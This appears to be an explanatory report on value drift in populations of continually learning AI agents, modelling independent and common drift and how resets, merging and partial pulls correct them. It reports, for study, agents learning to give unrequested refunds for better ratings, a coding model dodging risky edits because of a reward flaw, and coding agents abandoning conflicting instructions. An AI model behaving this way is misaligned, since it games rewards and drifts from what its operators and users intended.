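# Independent and common value drift in populations of continually learning AI agents

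## How agents that learn after release can drift, separately or together

A large language model produces text by running a user's words through a large set of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets during training. Developers have mostly frozen those weights before release, so every user gets the same model and nothing a user types one day affects its answers the next. An AI agent is a large language model given a job and the tools to do it, such as tools for searching files, running code or issuing refunds.

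Agents increasingly carry over what they learn from one job to the next. A coding agent keeps a file of notes about a project, a chatbot stores facts about a customer, and at least one company retrains its coding model on users' reactions several times a day. A continually learning agent is an AI agent whose weights, memory or stored instructions keep changing while it is in use. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, similarly requires that the agent undergo persistent updates during deployment.

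*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, points out that a safety test of the released version holds for every copy only while the copies stay the same over time and across users. Freezing kept them the same, but copies that learn diverge as they meet different customers and tasks. Copies can also learn from one source and change together, staying alike while they all move away from the version that was tested. Anyone who wants to restore the original behaviour needs to know which of these has happened.

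### Where the changes sit

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three places where learning can accumulate. Context is the text in front of the model during one session, including the conversation and the output of its tools. It shapes every later answer in that session and normally disappears at the end. A store is anything outside the session that the agent writes to and reads later, such as memory files or written-up skills. The weights are the model itself, and some systems adjust them based on experience during use.

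An agent's stored instructions are a text file, loaded at the start of every session, that describes its role and character. Some set-ups let the agent edit that file. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) also list an agent's tools and workflow structure among the parts that can change. For tracking values, a tool that the agent wrote for itself is much like a memory file, since the agent makes it once and uses it in later actions.

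Operators have a good reason to let agents learn after release, because it can improve their performance. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model on 109 tasks in four environments, with and without letting it build on its earlier attempts. The model's average success rate was 28.8% with nothing carried over, 49.4% when it could reread past attempts in its context, and 51.6% when its weights were updated as well.

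The places differ in how easily a person can inspect a change and undo it. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, rates self-description files highest on both counts, because a reviewer can compare two versions line by line and revert. Memory comes in the middle: a reviewer can read an entry without knowing how much it will sway later decisions. Weights come last. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) puts the difference in practical terms. An operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to cut a harmful pattern out of the weights reliably. (Putting the old weights back whole is easy enough. The hard part is keeping the useful learning.)

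Readable text can still change an agent a good deal. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that memory by itself may let an agent's effective alignment evolve, and *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) provides some experimental support. The experimenters swapped accumulated memories between pairs of simulated agents. The swapped memories were enough to change the recipients' scores on a personality test, and they also governed the recipients' later behavior in a restarted simulation.

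Any of these places can belong to one copy or to all of them. Context is almost inherently private. A store can hold one copy's notes, or it can be a shared store, which several agents write to and read from. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives an early example, in which several coding sub-agents work from the same instruction file. Weights can also be private or shared. Mirtaheri and colleagues put the learning into a small add-on to the weights, so an agent can specialise in one workplace while the base model stays unchanged for everyone else. Cursor, which makes a code editor, centralises the learning in its Composer model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' reactions into a reward signal and shipping one retrained model as often as every five hours.

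### What counts as value drift

Value drift is a change in what an agent favours or refuses, measured by giving the same tests to the agent and to an unchanged copy saved at its first release.

Value drift is a change in an agent's propensities, which are what it tends to do, including when it refuses, how honest it is and how it decides. Pacchiardi and colleagues separate propensities from capabilities and factual knowledge. Learning that a shop has moved its returns desk adds to an agent's knowledge, and getting quicker at looking up orders improves its capabilities, so neither counts as value drift. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for memory. Stored knowledge can become inaccurate, for instance through repeated summarising, whereas goal drift occurs when accumulated bias in memory shifts behaviour away from the original instructions.

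In practice, false beliefs can be hard to distinguish from new preferences. An agent that has wrongly noted "refunds need no receipt" will give more refunds, and counting refunds alone won't show which of the two caused the increase. A tester can partly separate them by showing the correct policy to both the agent and its saved copy, then comparing what they do.

Researchers measure drift from different starting points. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compares a simulated persona's values over its whole history with its values in its first two conversations. This captures later changes, but anything that went wrong during those two conversations becomes part of the baseline. A tester with a saved copy of the original agent can measure from the true start, and can run the copy twice to see how much the scores vary by chance.

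*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 25 agents, all running the same model, that competed for water. Each had an original profile that it could not alter and a current profile, at first identical, that it could revise on reflection, so the two could be compared. Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles, 27 of which were rules against fooling oneself, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Measuring only distance from the original profile would count every added boundary as drift, though many people would call the quoted one an improvement. Ng and colleagues also warn that a profile records stated values, which an agent's actions need not follow.

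An agent that drifts from its saved copy does not always get worse. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes this point about agents that reflect on conflicting aims and work out a simpler set of values to cover them. Some of the resulting values would be welcome and some atrocious. The saved copy may also have had faults. Distance from it measures how much the agent has changed, but deciding whether to undo the change requires a separate judgement.

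### One hundred copies of one agent

Suppose a retailer deploys 100 copies of a customer-service agent. Shao and colleagues supply the habit to watch for: a service agent learns from its memory that refunds go with good feedback, and begins to offer refunds that nobody asked for. Every month an observer gives all 100 copies, and the saved copy, the same test cases in which company policy rules out a refund. An agent's value score is the share of those cases in which it pays anyway. Say the saved copy pays in 10% of them. (All the retailer's figures are invented.)

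In the first case, each copy keeps its own notes and shares nothing. One copy spends its first week dealing with fraudsters and writes itself a warning about serial returners. Another meets a run of customers with broken kettles and notes that people usually tell the truth. Early notes affect how a copy interprets later complaints, so a chance start can become a habit. After six months, the observer finds copies ranging from 3% to 18%. The average is still close to 10%, so the retailer's total refund bill has hardly changed. This is independent drift, in which each agent changes because of its own chance experiences, and its changes are unrelated to those in other agents. Customers will notice that one copy refunds a complaint that another refuses.

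*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) describes a small simulation in which five agents began with identical preferences but diverged after having different experiences. One settled into an impulsive disposition by step 7, another became calm around step 75, and a third stayed alert throughout. The other two ended up pessimistic, one of them only at step 508 after changing disposition twice. Because the designers had built in a feedback loop between reflection and habit, the run illustrates how identical agents can diverge but is weak evidence about how often deployed agents do.

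In the second case, all 100 copies read and write one shared memory, and the retailer updates their weights together from the same customer ratings. Customers who get refunds leave five stars. When one copy concludes that granting refunds earns better ratings, the rest read its note. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls reflection in shared memory "infectious". After six months, the observer finds that every copy pays refunds in 28% to 32% of cases. The cause is a common push, a steady pressure that moves every agent in the same direction. Nobody complains about inconsistency, and comparing the copies reveals almost no difference. The observer sees the change only by running the saved copy, which still pays refunds in 10% of cases.

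The population mean is the average value score of all agents at one moment, and the spread is the variance of those scores at that moment. The observer found that the spread grew while the mean held steady in the first case, and that the mean moved while the spread stayed small in the second.

The mean and the spread of a population's values need to be measured separately, because a change in one is not a reliable guide to a change in the other. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) reports both for a simulated population of agents holding opinions on eight topics, with no outside campaign. The mean shifted on every topic, by amounts ranging from −0.15 to +0.15. The spread also shrank on every topic, to between 55% and 71% of its starting value, but the size of the shift in the mean was only weakly correlated with the loss of spread (0.17).

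### Direction and contact

The retailer's two cases differ in two ways. In the first, the copies change separately and in no particular direction. In the second, the change reaches all copies through one channel and keeps the same direction. Change can be separate or shared, with or without a consistent direction, so four combinations are possible.

| | Directionless | Directional |
|---|---|---|
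| **Independent: each copy changes on its own** | Independent drift. Private notes record different accidents, and the copies scatter. | A common push without contact. Separate copies meet the same pressure and move the same way. |
| **Common: one change reaches every copy** | Common shocks. All copies jump together, now one way and now another. | A common push through a shared channel. One store or one update carries all copies steadily the same way. |

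The familiar contrast between random drift and selection comes from population genetics. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) applies it to groups of language-model agents and examines when chance shapes the outcome and when a systematic bias does, though both can operate at once. In the retailer example, this contrast is between the top-left and bottom-right cells.

Work on the top-left cell often models an agent's drift as a random walk. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a model by Lam and colleagues in which agents diffuse away from their starting state, faster when their experiences vary more. Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, shows a superficially similar pattern. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that the average content of posts settled quickly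 while individual posts remained very different from one another. However, they measured what the posts were about, which can change without any change in an agent's values.

Composer is a mild commercial example of the bottom-right cell. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues report that the editing rate would have kept falling steeply if they had not noticed and changed the reward.

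A common shock is a one-off change that affects every agent in the same way but has no lasting direction. In November a product recall fills the retailer's shared store with notes about faulty goods, and all 100 copies become generous. In January a fraud warning makes them all strict. The standard mathematical model for large populations, used in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives each agent its own random disturbance and adds a second one that is the same for every agent. An observer cannot tell a shock from a push after a single month, because all 100 agents move together in either case.

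Agents that are kept apart can still drift in the same direction (the top-right cell), so separation is a weaker safeguard than it looks. For example, if customers everywhere thank an agent for a refund and complain about a refusal, each of the copies with private notes learns to favor refunds without reading another's notes.

The pressure can also come from the model itself, since all the copies start with the same trained leanings. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted moving away from security or privacy. Violations tended to increase as context accumulated. The leaning is not universal, since one of the three models tested, Grok Code Fast 1, mostly drifted little. But copies of a model that has it will probably tend to drift in the same direction.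 The moral boundaries in *MicroVerse* might also come from the model's training, although Ng and colleagues could not separate that explanation from the effects of scarcity or of the reflection prompt.

A steady pressure has the same effect on the population mean whether it reaches the copies through one shared store or through 100 unconnected conversations, and "common push" covers both. The route matters for prevention, because cutting the copies off from the shared store stops only the pressure that arrives through it.

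### Reset and re-aggregation

A retailer that dislikes its test results can reset an agent to its saved copy or use re-aggregation, which replaces all agents with a merged or averaged version of their present states. A gentler form of reset, the partial pull, moves an agent a fixed fraction of the way back to the saved copy at each step, which lets it keep some of what it has learned.

A reset has to cover every place where changes are stored. Tallam gave an agent a new self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers, let it build up memories under that description, and then restored the original description but left the memories alone. The untouched agent scored 2.0 for decisiveness, the altered one 7.0, and the restored one 5.4, so about two thirds of the shift remained. The test used one model and five tasks, with a second model as judge, so the exact fraction means little, but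 it is fairly clear that the memories kept influencing the agent after the altered description was gone.

Re-aggregation uses only the agents as they are now, so it needs no saved copy, and it keeps whatever they have learned in common. This appeals to an operator who does not want to lose six months of experience, but what the copies have in common may be the drift itself. The retailer could apply either correction to the copies that scattered or to the ones that moved together, so it needs to know which correction undoes which kind of drift.

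## What independent and common drift do to the average and the spread

A simple model treats an agent's value score as a running total of small daily changes, some specific to that agent and some common to the whole population. An operator can use this model to calculate the mean and spread to expect from each kind of drift.

### The model

Write x_i(t) for the value score of agent i on day t. The saved copy scores 0, a positive score means more generous with refunds than the saved copy, and a negative score means stricter. (A refund rate cannot fall below 0%, so think of the score as points on a scale with no ends.) Every agent starts at 0, and each day its score changes by the sum of three amounts:

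x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + μ + c(t) + e_i(t)

- μ is the common push, a fixed amount such as 0.1 points that every agent gains every day.
- c(t) is the common shock on day t. It is random but the same for all agents, averages zero in the long run and has variance γ².
- e_i(t) is the independent change. It is random and separate for each agent, averages zero and has variance σ².

The random amounts on one day are unrelated to those on any other day, and the common shocks are unrelated to the independent changes. For the retailer, customers' steady preference for refunds belongs in μ, a product recall in c(t), and a run of broken kettles that only one copy deals with in e_i(t).

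When each agent trains its own weights, the training method adds independent change. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, computes each adjustment from a small random sample of the data. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) cites evidence that this sampling noise keeps changing a network's weights long after its error has stopped falling.

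Biologists use almost the same model for fossils. *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* (Ergon, 2026) describes a species' average trait as moving by a mean step plus a random step.

### From daily changes to the mean and the spread

Adding up t days of changes gives

x_i(t) = μt + C(t) + E_i(t)

where C(t) is the total of the common shocks so far and E_i(t) is the total of agent i's own changes.

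The variances of unrelated random amounts add. After two days, the total random change is e(1) + e(2). Its square is e(1)² + e(2)² + 2e(1)e(2), and the last term averages zero because the two changes are unrelated. So E_i(t) has variance σ²t and standard deviation σ√t, and an agent's typical distance from its starting point doubles when the time quadruples. The push doesn't cancel in this way, so its total doubles when the time doubles.

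The push and the common shocks do not affect the spread, however large they are. The spread is calculated from the difference between each agent's score and the population mean. Both contain μt and C(t), which cancel, leaving the agent's own total minus the average of all agents' own totals. The expected spread is therefore σ²t, using the usual variance formula, which divides by N − 1. Dividing by N makes it 1% smaller for 100 agents.

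The population mean is

m(t) = μt + C(t) + the average of all the E_i(t)

Its expected value is μt, since the other two terms average zero. Its variance describes how much the mean would differ if the operator could run the whole population again from the start. The common shocks contribute γ²t. The N independent totals add up to something with variance Nσ²t, and dividing that sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²t/N. The variance of the mean is therefore

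(γ² + σ²/N)t

Adding agents shrinks only the σ² term, so it reduces how much independent changes move the mean, but not how much common shocks or the push move it.

### One hundred agents over 400 days

The table gives results for N = 100, σ = 1 and a push of μ = 0.1 points a day, with no common shocks. It then gives the standard deviation of the mean when common shocks with γ = 0.5 are added.

| | Day 100 | Day 400 |
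|---|---|---|
| Distance the push has moved the mean | 10 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of one agent, no shocks | 10 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the mean, no shocks | 1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the mean, γ = 0.5 | 5.1 | 10.2 |

At day 100, common drift has moved a typical agent exactly as far as independent drift has. An observer following one agent would struggle to tell the two apart, but in the population mean, common drift is already ten times as large as the noise from independent drift.

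Individual histories can be misleading. Ergon shows two simulated lineages that share a mean step of 0.1 and a step variance of 10. Both look like steady trends, but in opposite directions. Over 1,000 steps, the expected movement and the standard deviation are both 100, so about one run in six should end below its starting point. A weak but persistent pressure should look like noise over short spans and like a trend over long ones, as *Through Time and Across Traits* explains for human evolution.

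Common shocks remove most of the benefit of averaging. With γ = 0.5, the variance of the mean at day 400 is (0.25 + 0.01) × 400 = 104, so its standard deviation rises from 2 to about 10.2. Increasing the population from 100 agents to 10,000 would only lower it to 10.0. The expected spread stays at 400 (a standard deviation of 20), the same as without the shocks.

The same γ can describe quite different histories. A half-point shift up or down every day has variance 0.25, and so does a five-point jump, up or down, that happens once every 100 days on average. The jump looks more like a bad update, and the population might seem steady for months before it happens.

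### How much the copies have in common

The correlation between two agents' daily changes measures how far they move together from day to day. Their changes share only c(t), so their covariance is γ². Each change has variance γ² + σ², which makes the correlation

ρ = γ²/(γ² + σ²)

In the example with shocks, ρ is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula from survey sampling to calculate how many independent AI auditors a correlated group is equivalent to. A group of N is equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent auditors, which approaches 1/ρ as N grows. In the drift example, the mean of 100 agents is about as steady as the mean of 4.8 independent agents, and adding more agents cannot raise that equivalent number above five.

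The push does not appear in the formula for ρ because correlation measures how changes vary together around their averages, and a constant push only shifts those averages. With γ = 0, the agents' changes have zero correlation, yet by day 400 the push has moved the population's average by 40 points. An operator therefore can't rule out common drift by finding that the agents' changes are uncorrelated.

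Research suggests that copies of one model can share much of their error. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a small language model repeatedly read memos about a fictional company and estimate its revenue. If the reading errors had been independent, averaging 32 readings of a memo should have cut the variance of the estimate's error from 7,627 to 2,678. The measured variance fell only from 9,177 to 7,510. Some of the remaining variance came from error in the memo itself, which the prediction already included. Bara estimated the correlation between the reading errors at 0.719.

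*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found something similar for whole tasks. Two agents running the same model failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. Failures also coincided more often than independence would predict when the agents never saw each other's output. Using models from different vendors weakened this association but did not remove it.

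These figures are more a warning than an estimate of ρ for value drift, because both studies gave the agents the same material, and some inputs are hard for every agent. Deployed copies meet different customers, which should lower the correlation between their changes, but copies that share a store still get the same material.

### When the kind of drift matters for harm

Suppose an agent becomes dangerous once its score is more than 20 points above or below the saved copy's. The total of many small random changes roughly follows a bell curve, so we can use the model to calculate the share of agents past this limit on any day. The table uses σ = 1, μ = 0.1 and no common shocks.

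| Share of agents past the line | Independent changes only | Push only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 100 | 4.6% | 0% | 16% |
| Day 200 | 16% | 0% (all exactly at the line) | 50% |
| Day 400 | 32% | 100% | 84% |

Independent changes alone produce a few dangerous agents fairly early, about half of them too generous and half too strict. The common push alone produces none for 200 days, and then all 100 agents become dangerous at the same time. An operator who waits for incidents before acting gets some warning when the changes are independent, but none when the push is common.

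When both kinds of drift are present, almost all the agents that cross the line do so in the direction of the common drift. At day 100, 15.9% of agents are past the line on that side and only 0.1% on the other. By day 400, common drift alone would have carried every agent across the line, but independent drift has kept about a sixth of them from crossing.

Common shocks make the outcome less predictable, and an operator running a single population learns only afterwards how far they have moved it. With γ = 0.5 and no push, the accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of 5 points by day 100. In about one population in twenty, they will have moved every agent at least 10 points in one direction or the other. A population moved exactly 10 points toward the line has 16% of its agents past it, the same as the population under the push.

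A danger line treats an agent one point over it as no better than an agent 50 points over. If harm instead grows with the square of the distance from the saved copy, the expected loss per agent (with γ = 0) is the variance plus the square of the mean:

σ²t + μ²t²

The two terms are equal at t = σ²/μ², which is day 100 in the example. By day 400, the independent changes contribute 400 and the push contributes 1,600. The crossover date depends heavily on the size of the push. With μ = 0.01, it would come after 10,000 days, or more than 27 years, and independent changes would cause most of the damage over any period the retailer cares about.

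The right loss also depends on whether one agent's mistakes can offset another's. The retailer's total refund bill depends on the population mean, so a generous copy and a strict copy roughly cancel out. If the loss is the square of the mean's distance from zero, it equals (γ² + σ²/N)t + μ²t². With 100 agents and no shocks, the push contributes more than the noise after one day. With γ = 0.5, this takes 26 days. But another copy's generosity doesn't help a customer who was wrongly refused, so the per-agent loss is the right measure for that kind of harm.

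### Common risk in fleets of financial agents

Banks have long faced a version of this problem, since a loan portfolio is safe only if the borrowers do not all default together. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply the mathematics of loan portfolios to a group of AI agents built on one model.

In Nagaraj and Lee's basic set-up, each agent's harm has two parts. One comes from a common shock, such as a bad model update, which has a small probability of occurring and affects agents according to their exposure. The other is random and particular to the agent. They measure the fleet's risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst few percent of cases.

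They prove that as the fleet grows, the risk from independent drift averages out, while the risk from the common shock does not shrink. In their example, the shock has size 1 and strikes 3% of the time, and each agent's own harm averages 0.15, so the expected harm is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. The expected shortfall is the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. In a large fleet, those cases include every case in which the shock strikes, so the shock contributes 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 and the expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. In simulations of fleets of up to 2,048 agents, the expected shortfall settled at 0.752.

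This is the γ² term again, the part of the mean's variance that adding agents cannot reduce. A later chapter of the monograph extends the result to shared jumps that occur at random times, a case closer to accumulating drift.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that running every agent on a different model may not solve the problem if the agents respond to one another. Suppose each agent adds a fraction λ of the other agents' average harm to the harm it would do alone. The fleet's average harm is then λ times itself plus the average harm the agents would do alone, so it equals the average they would do alone divided by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, the fleet does twice the harm its agents would do alone.

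A constant λ, the agents' responsiveness to their peers, only amplifies existing effects. Without a common shock, the average of a large fleet is higher but still predictable. The average becomes less predictable if λ rises in bad conditions, for example because agents under time pressure defer more to their peers. Since all the agents face the same conditions, their responsiveness rises together and the fleet average jumps, even though no two agents share a model or a shock. In the illustration, λ is 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 under stress, which occurs in 3% of cases. The fleet's average harm is 0.167 in normal conditions and 0.375 under stress. Expected harm is 0.173, and the expected shortfall is 0.292.

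Separating the agents into groups that face independent conditions reduces the excess of expected shortfall over expected harm, from about 0.12 with one group to 0.023 with 16 groups and 0.011 with 64. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a market-wide crisis would still hit all the groups.

The proof also requires each agent's own harm to average more than zero. This assumption is natural for harm but not for a value score that can move in either direction. If independent changes average zero, as e_i(t) does in the drift model, dividing by 1 − λ still gives zero, so a large fleet gains no common risk this way. The agents' responses can only amplify an average push that already exists. The retailer's copies have such a push if customers everywhere reward refunds, even when each copy runs on a different model.

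It is unknown whether real agents behave this way. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in responsiveness under stress a conjecture that no experiment has tested. In an experiment they cite by Hansen and Lee, language models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for human professionals, which suggests that λ is usually low. Models explicitly instructed to maximise profit did start to follow the crowd when it was profitable, so λ probably depends a good deal on how the operator sets up the agents. All the numbers in the monograph's illustrations are invented, and Nagaraj and Lee regard the problem of estimating the real ones as largely unsolved.

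### Where the model is too simple

The drift model follows one score, but an agent has many values that could change at once. Its honesty could change while its refund score stays stable, and changes that look random on one test may have a clear direction across several.

The model also adds the same push to every agent. Nagaraj and Lee let agents differ in their exposure to a common shock, and agents probably differ in their exposure to a push too, since a copy that handles many complaints has more chances to learn from them. If exposure varies between agents with a standard deviation of 20%, a push that moves the average agent 40 points also produces a standard deviation of 8 points between agents. The push then adds to the spread as well as moving the average, so the model's separation of the two is only approximate.

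The assumptions that rates are constant and daily changes are unrelated are harder to defend. A chance change can become a habit, as with the retailer's copies, and then influence later changes. In the extreme case, an agent repeats its first-day change every day. The standard deviation then grows as σt, so with σ = 1 it reaches 400 points at day 400 instead of 20. The agents still drift independently of each other, but the loss from their drift grows with t², as fast as the loss from the push. With μ = 0.1, the loss from the push would therefore always be smaller.

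Drift may also slow down. In a random walk, nothing pulls a score back, so the variance keeps growing, which *Practical Guide and Review of Fossil Tip-Dating in Phylogenetics* notes can be unrealistic for biological traits. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) compared the output probabilities of three open language models with those of a fixed reference, GPT-4.1, at each turn of a conversation. The gap fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing steadily.

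Dongre and colleagues measured context drift, the loss of a user's goals or instructions within one short conversation. They distinguish this from a departure from intended values. Their result doesn't show that agents that learn for months will settle in the same way. If some do, the formulas for σ²t and μt will overstate how far those agents eventually drift, though they can still describe the early period, before any pull back towards the start has much effect.

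## What resets and averaging can undo in the model

After 400 days without correction, the 100 agents of the drift model (σ = 1, μ = 0.1, no common shocks) score an average of 40 points above the saved copy, with a standard deviation of 20 points around that average. An operator can correct them toward the saved copy, which stays at 0, or toward their own average, which moves with them. Correcting toward the average can remove the differences between agents but not the movement they share.

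### Resetting every agent to the saved copy

The idea of controlling drift with resets predates language-model agents. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software models detailed enough to behave like human brains. Copies of one emulation would start with the same motives, but different experiences might change those motives. Shulman proposed saving one well-tested version, letting each copy work for a short time, then deleting it and starting a fresh copy from the saved version.

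In the drift model, an agent that was reset s days ago has an expected squared distance from the saved copy of σ²s + μ²s². If the operator resets every T days, s runs from 0 to T again and again. Over that range s averages T/2 and s² averages T²/3, so the time-averaged squared distance is

σ²T/2 + μ²T²/3

Without resets, the squared distance keeps growing for as long as the agents run. With them, it depends only on T.

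| | Average squared distance from independent drift | Average squared distance from the push | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset every 25 days | 12.5 | 2.1 | 14.6 |
| Reset every 100 days | 50 | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| No reset in 400 days | 200 | 533 | 733 |

Resetting four times as often cuts the independent part by a factor of four and the part from the push by a factor of 16. Under resets, common shocks behave like independent drift and add γ²T/2.

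The push resumes at once because the reset changes the agents but not their customers. Each fresh copy starts gaining 0.1 points a day again, and just before the next reset the population mean is back at μT, which is 2.5 points for T = 25 and 10 points for T = 100. The operator therefore has to keep resetting as long as the pressure lasts, whereas a past common shock does not tend to come back once a reset has cleared it.

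These results depend on the saved copy being sound. If the released version was already five points too generous, every reset restores that fault in all 100 agents. Shulman suggested exhaustive psychological testing of the saved version, and one round of tests would cover every copy made from it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, which examines how an institution run by AI systems could keep its values for millions of years, describes a second benefit of frequent resets. An agent that runs for only a day can take in just a day's worth of material, so testers can concentrate on short inputs.

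The reset also has to clear every store that carries the change, and some content can be stored in two places. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that become misaligned as they adapt, lists summaries of long-term memory among the files that make up an agent's standing instructions, and counts the memory module as a separate part. An operator who wiped only the memory module would leave those summaries in place.

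A reset can fail if it misses a store. Suppose half of the push accumulates in memory files that the reset does not touch. Resetting every 25 days holds the other half to 1.25 points, but the half in the files reaches 20 points by day 400. If the missed store is shared between agents, a fresh copy takes on everything in it as soon as it starts reading.

Resets also don't undo harm that an agent has already done, such as the refunds the retailer wrongly paid. If an agent is dangerous when its score is more than 20 points from the saved copy's, then about 0.025% of agents are dangerous just before a 25-day reset, compared with 16% before a 100-day reset. The 25-day schedule therefore looks safe, unlike the 100-day one, but only if drift is slow. Even a daily reset may come too late if an agent can do lasting damage in a single day.

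### Merging the agents into their average

Re-aggregation replaces all 100 agents with copies of one merged agent. Suppose the merged agent's value score is exactly the average of the 100 scores. (A later section covers how far this holds in trials on real models.) Every agent now has the same score, so the spread falls to zero, then grows again by σ² a day until the next merge.

Replacing 100 numbers with their average does not change the average, so the population mean is the same after any number of merges as it would have been without them. Under independent drift alone, the mean's standard deviation at day 400 is still 2 points, compared with 20 for an agent left alone. This is a very good result for an operator who faces only independent drift, because the merged version would take 40,000 days, or about 110 years, to drift as far as a lone agent typically does in 400 days.

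Merging does not reduce the push. At day 400 the merged version is 40 points above the saved copy, exactly where the agents' average would be without merging. Merging does not remove common shocks either, because they move every agent in the merge in the same way.

Xiao, Boyd and Kim (2007), in *Distributed average consensus with least-mean-square deviation*, proved a general version of this for networks of machines. In their model, each machine repeatedly moves its own value towards its neighbours' values, and a fresh random error then disturbs it. The machines' distances from their common average settle at a finite level, which depends on how heavily each machine weights its neighbours. The average itself performs a random walk under every choice of weights. (The paper gives the variance of that walk as t. For n machines with errors of variance 1, it should be t/n.)

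Xiao and colleagues suggest synchronizing the clocks in a computer network as one application. Clocks that adjust only to one another can agree to the millisecond and still all be wrong, and detecting the error requires comparing them with an outside clock. For drifting agents, the saved copy serves as that outside reference.

Merging also passes one agent's error to all the others, and how much this matters depends on the kind of merge. If one agent has gone 50 points astray and the other 99 have not moved, averaging the scores puts every agent half a point off, which is probably harmless. But if an operator merges agents by pooling their memory files, all 100 agents receive a faulty note in full, and any agent that acts on it may make the same mistake as the agent that wrote it.

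Frequent merging also stops an alarm based on disagreement from working. Comparing copies can reveal a push only if they differ in their exposure to it. In the earlier example, where exposure varied by 20%, the push left a standard deviation of 8 points between copies by day 400, and the most exposed copies would look odd enough to investigate. If the operator merges every 25 days, the push moves the mean only 2.5 points between merges, and the differences in exposure produce a standard deviation of half a point, which is too small to notice against the 5 points from independent drift.

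Some operators might combine the two corrections by storing each merged version and resetting agents to the latest one. This keeps the learning, but the version agents are reset to now moves with the push, becoming 2.5 points more generous at each merge. A tester who compares every version with its predecessor and tolerates changes of up to 5 points will usually approve all 16, and by day 400 the agents are 40 points from where they began. Comparing each version with the original saved copy would have exposed the problem by the third or fourth merge.

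Shulman's scheme contains a milder form of this risk. For jobs that take longer than a copy's short working life, Shulman proposed taking a new snapshot after the emulation had learned what the job required, then making copies from that. A snapshot taken after five days contains little drift, but drift accumulates if each new snapshot is taken from a copy of the previous one.

### Pulling agents part of the way back

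With a partial pull, the operator moves each agent a fraction k of the way back to the saved copy every day. The agent's score then follows

x_i(t+1) = (1 − k)x_i(t) + μ + c(t) + e_i(t)

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process. Its long-run behaviour follows from asking when the pull exactly balances the drift. The mean stops moving when the pull takes away as much each day as the push adds, so km = μ and

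m = μ/k

The variance settles in a similar way. Each day the pull multiplies it by (1 − k)² and independent drift adds σ², so it stops changing at v = (1 − k)²v + σ², which gives

v = σ²/(2k − k²)

For k = 0.1, the lasting offset is 1 point and the variance is 5.3 (a standard deviation of 2.3 points). The expected squared distance from the saved copy is 5.3 + 1 = 6.3, about what the operator would get from a full reset every 12 days. Common shocks leave the mean with a variance of γ²/(2k − k²). For γ = 0.5, the corresponding standard deviation is 1.1 points.

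The offset never disappears while the push continues, because there is no pull at exactly 0 and the push would move an agent away from it again. Other models of alignment produce the same kind of permanent gap. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), an AI system learns norms that change at a steady speed, and it ends up trailing them by that speed divided by its learning rate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats alignment as a share between 0 and 1, which human verification raises and drift pressure lowers. With constant verification effort V and constant pressure D, alignment settles at V/(V + D), which is one half when the two are equal. Without verification, it decays exponentially towards zero.

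Weak pulls do worse against a push than against independent drift. Lowering k from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the variance about tenfold, from 5.3 to 50. The offset also rises tenfold, from 1 point to 10, so its contribution to the squared distance rises a hundredfold, from 1 to 100. Strengthening the pull may also help less in practice than the formula suggests. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment that fine-tuned language models with a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. Making the penalty ten times as strong cut the average drift only from 4.26 to 2.29 percentage points. The comparison is loose because that penalty is not the same as k.

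Because the offset is steady, an operator who has measured it could bring the population mean back to 0 by aiming the pull at a version one point stricter than the saved copy. This works only while the push stays the same size. If customers stopped rewarding refunds, the agents would settle one point too strict.

Models may also limit their own drift to some extent. Dongre and colleagues describe drift within a conversation with an equation. Each turn adds a systematic bias that depends on how far the model has already drifted, adds a bounded random disturbance, and subtracts the effect of any reminder from the user. The bias can become a restoring force when the drift is large, for instance because the model goes back to relying on the most prominent parts of the conversation. An agent with this tendency would need less correction, provided the force pulled it towards the saved copy's values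 and not towards some other resting point.

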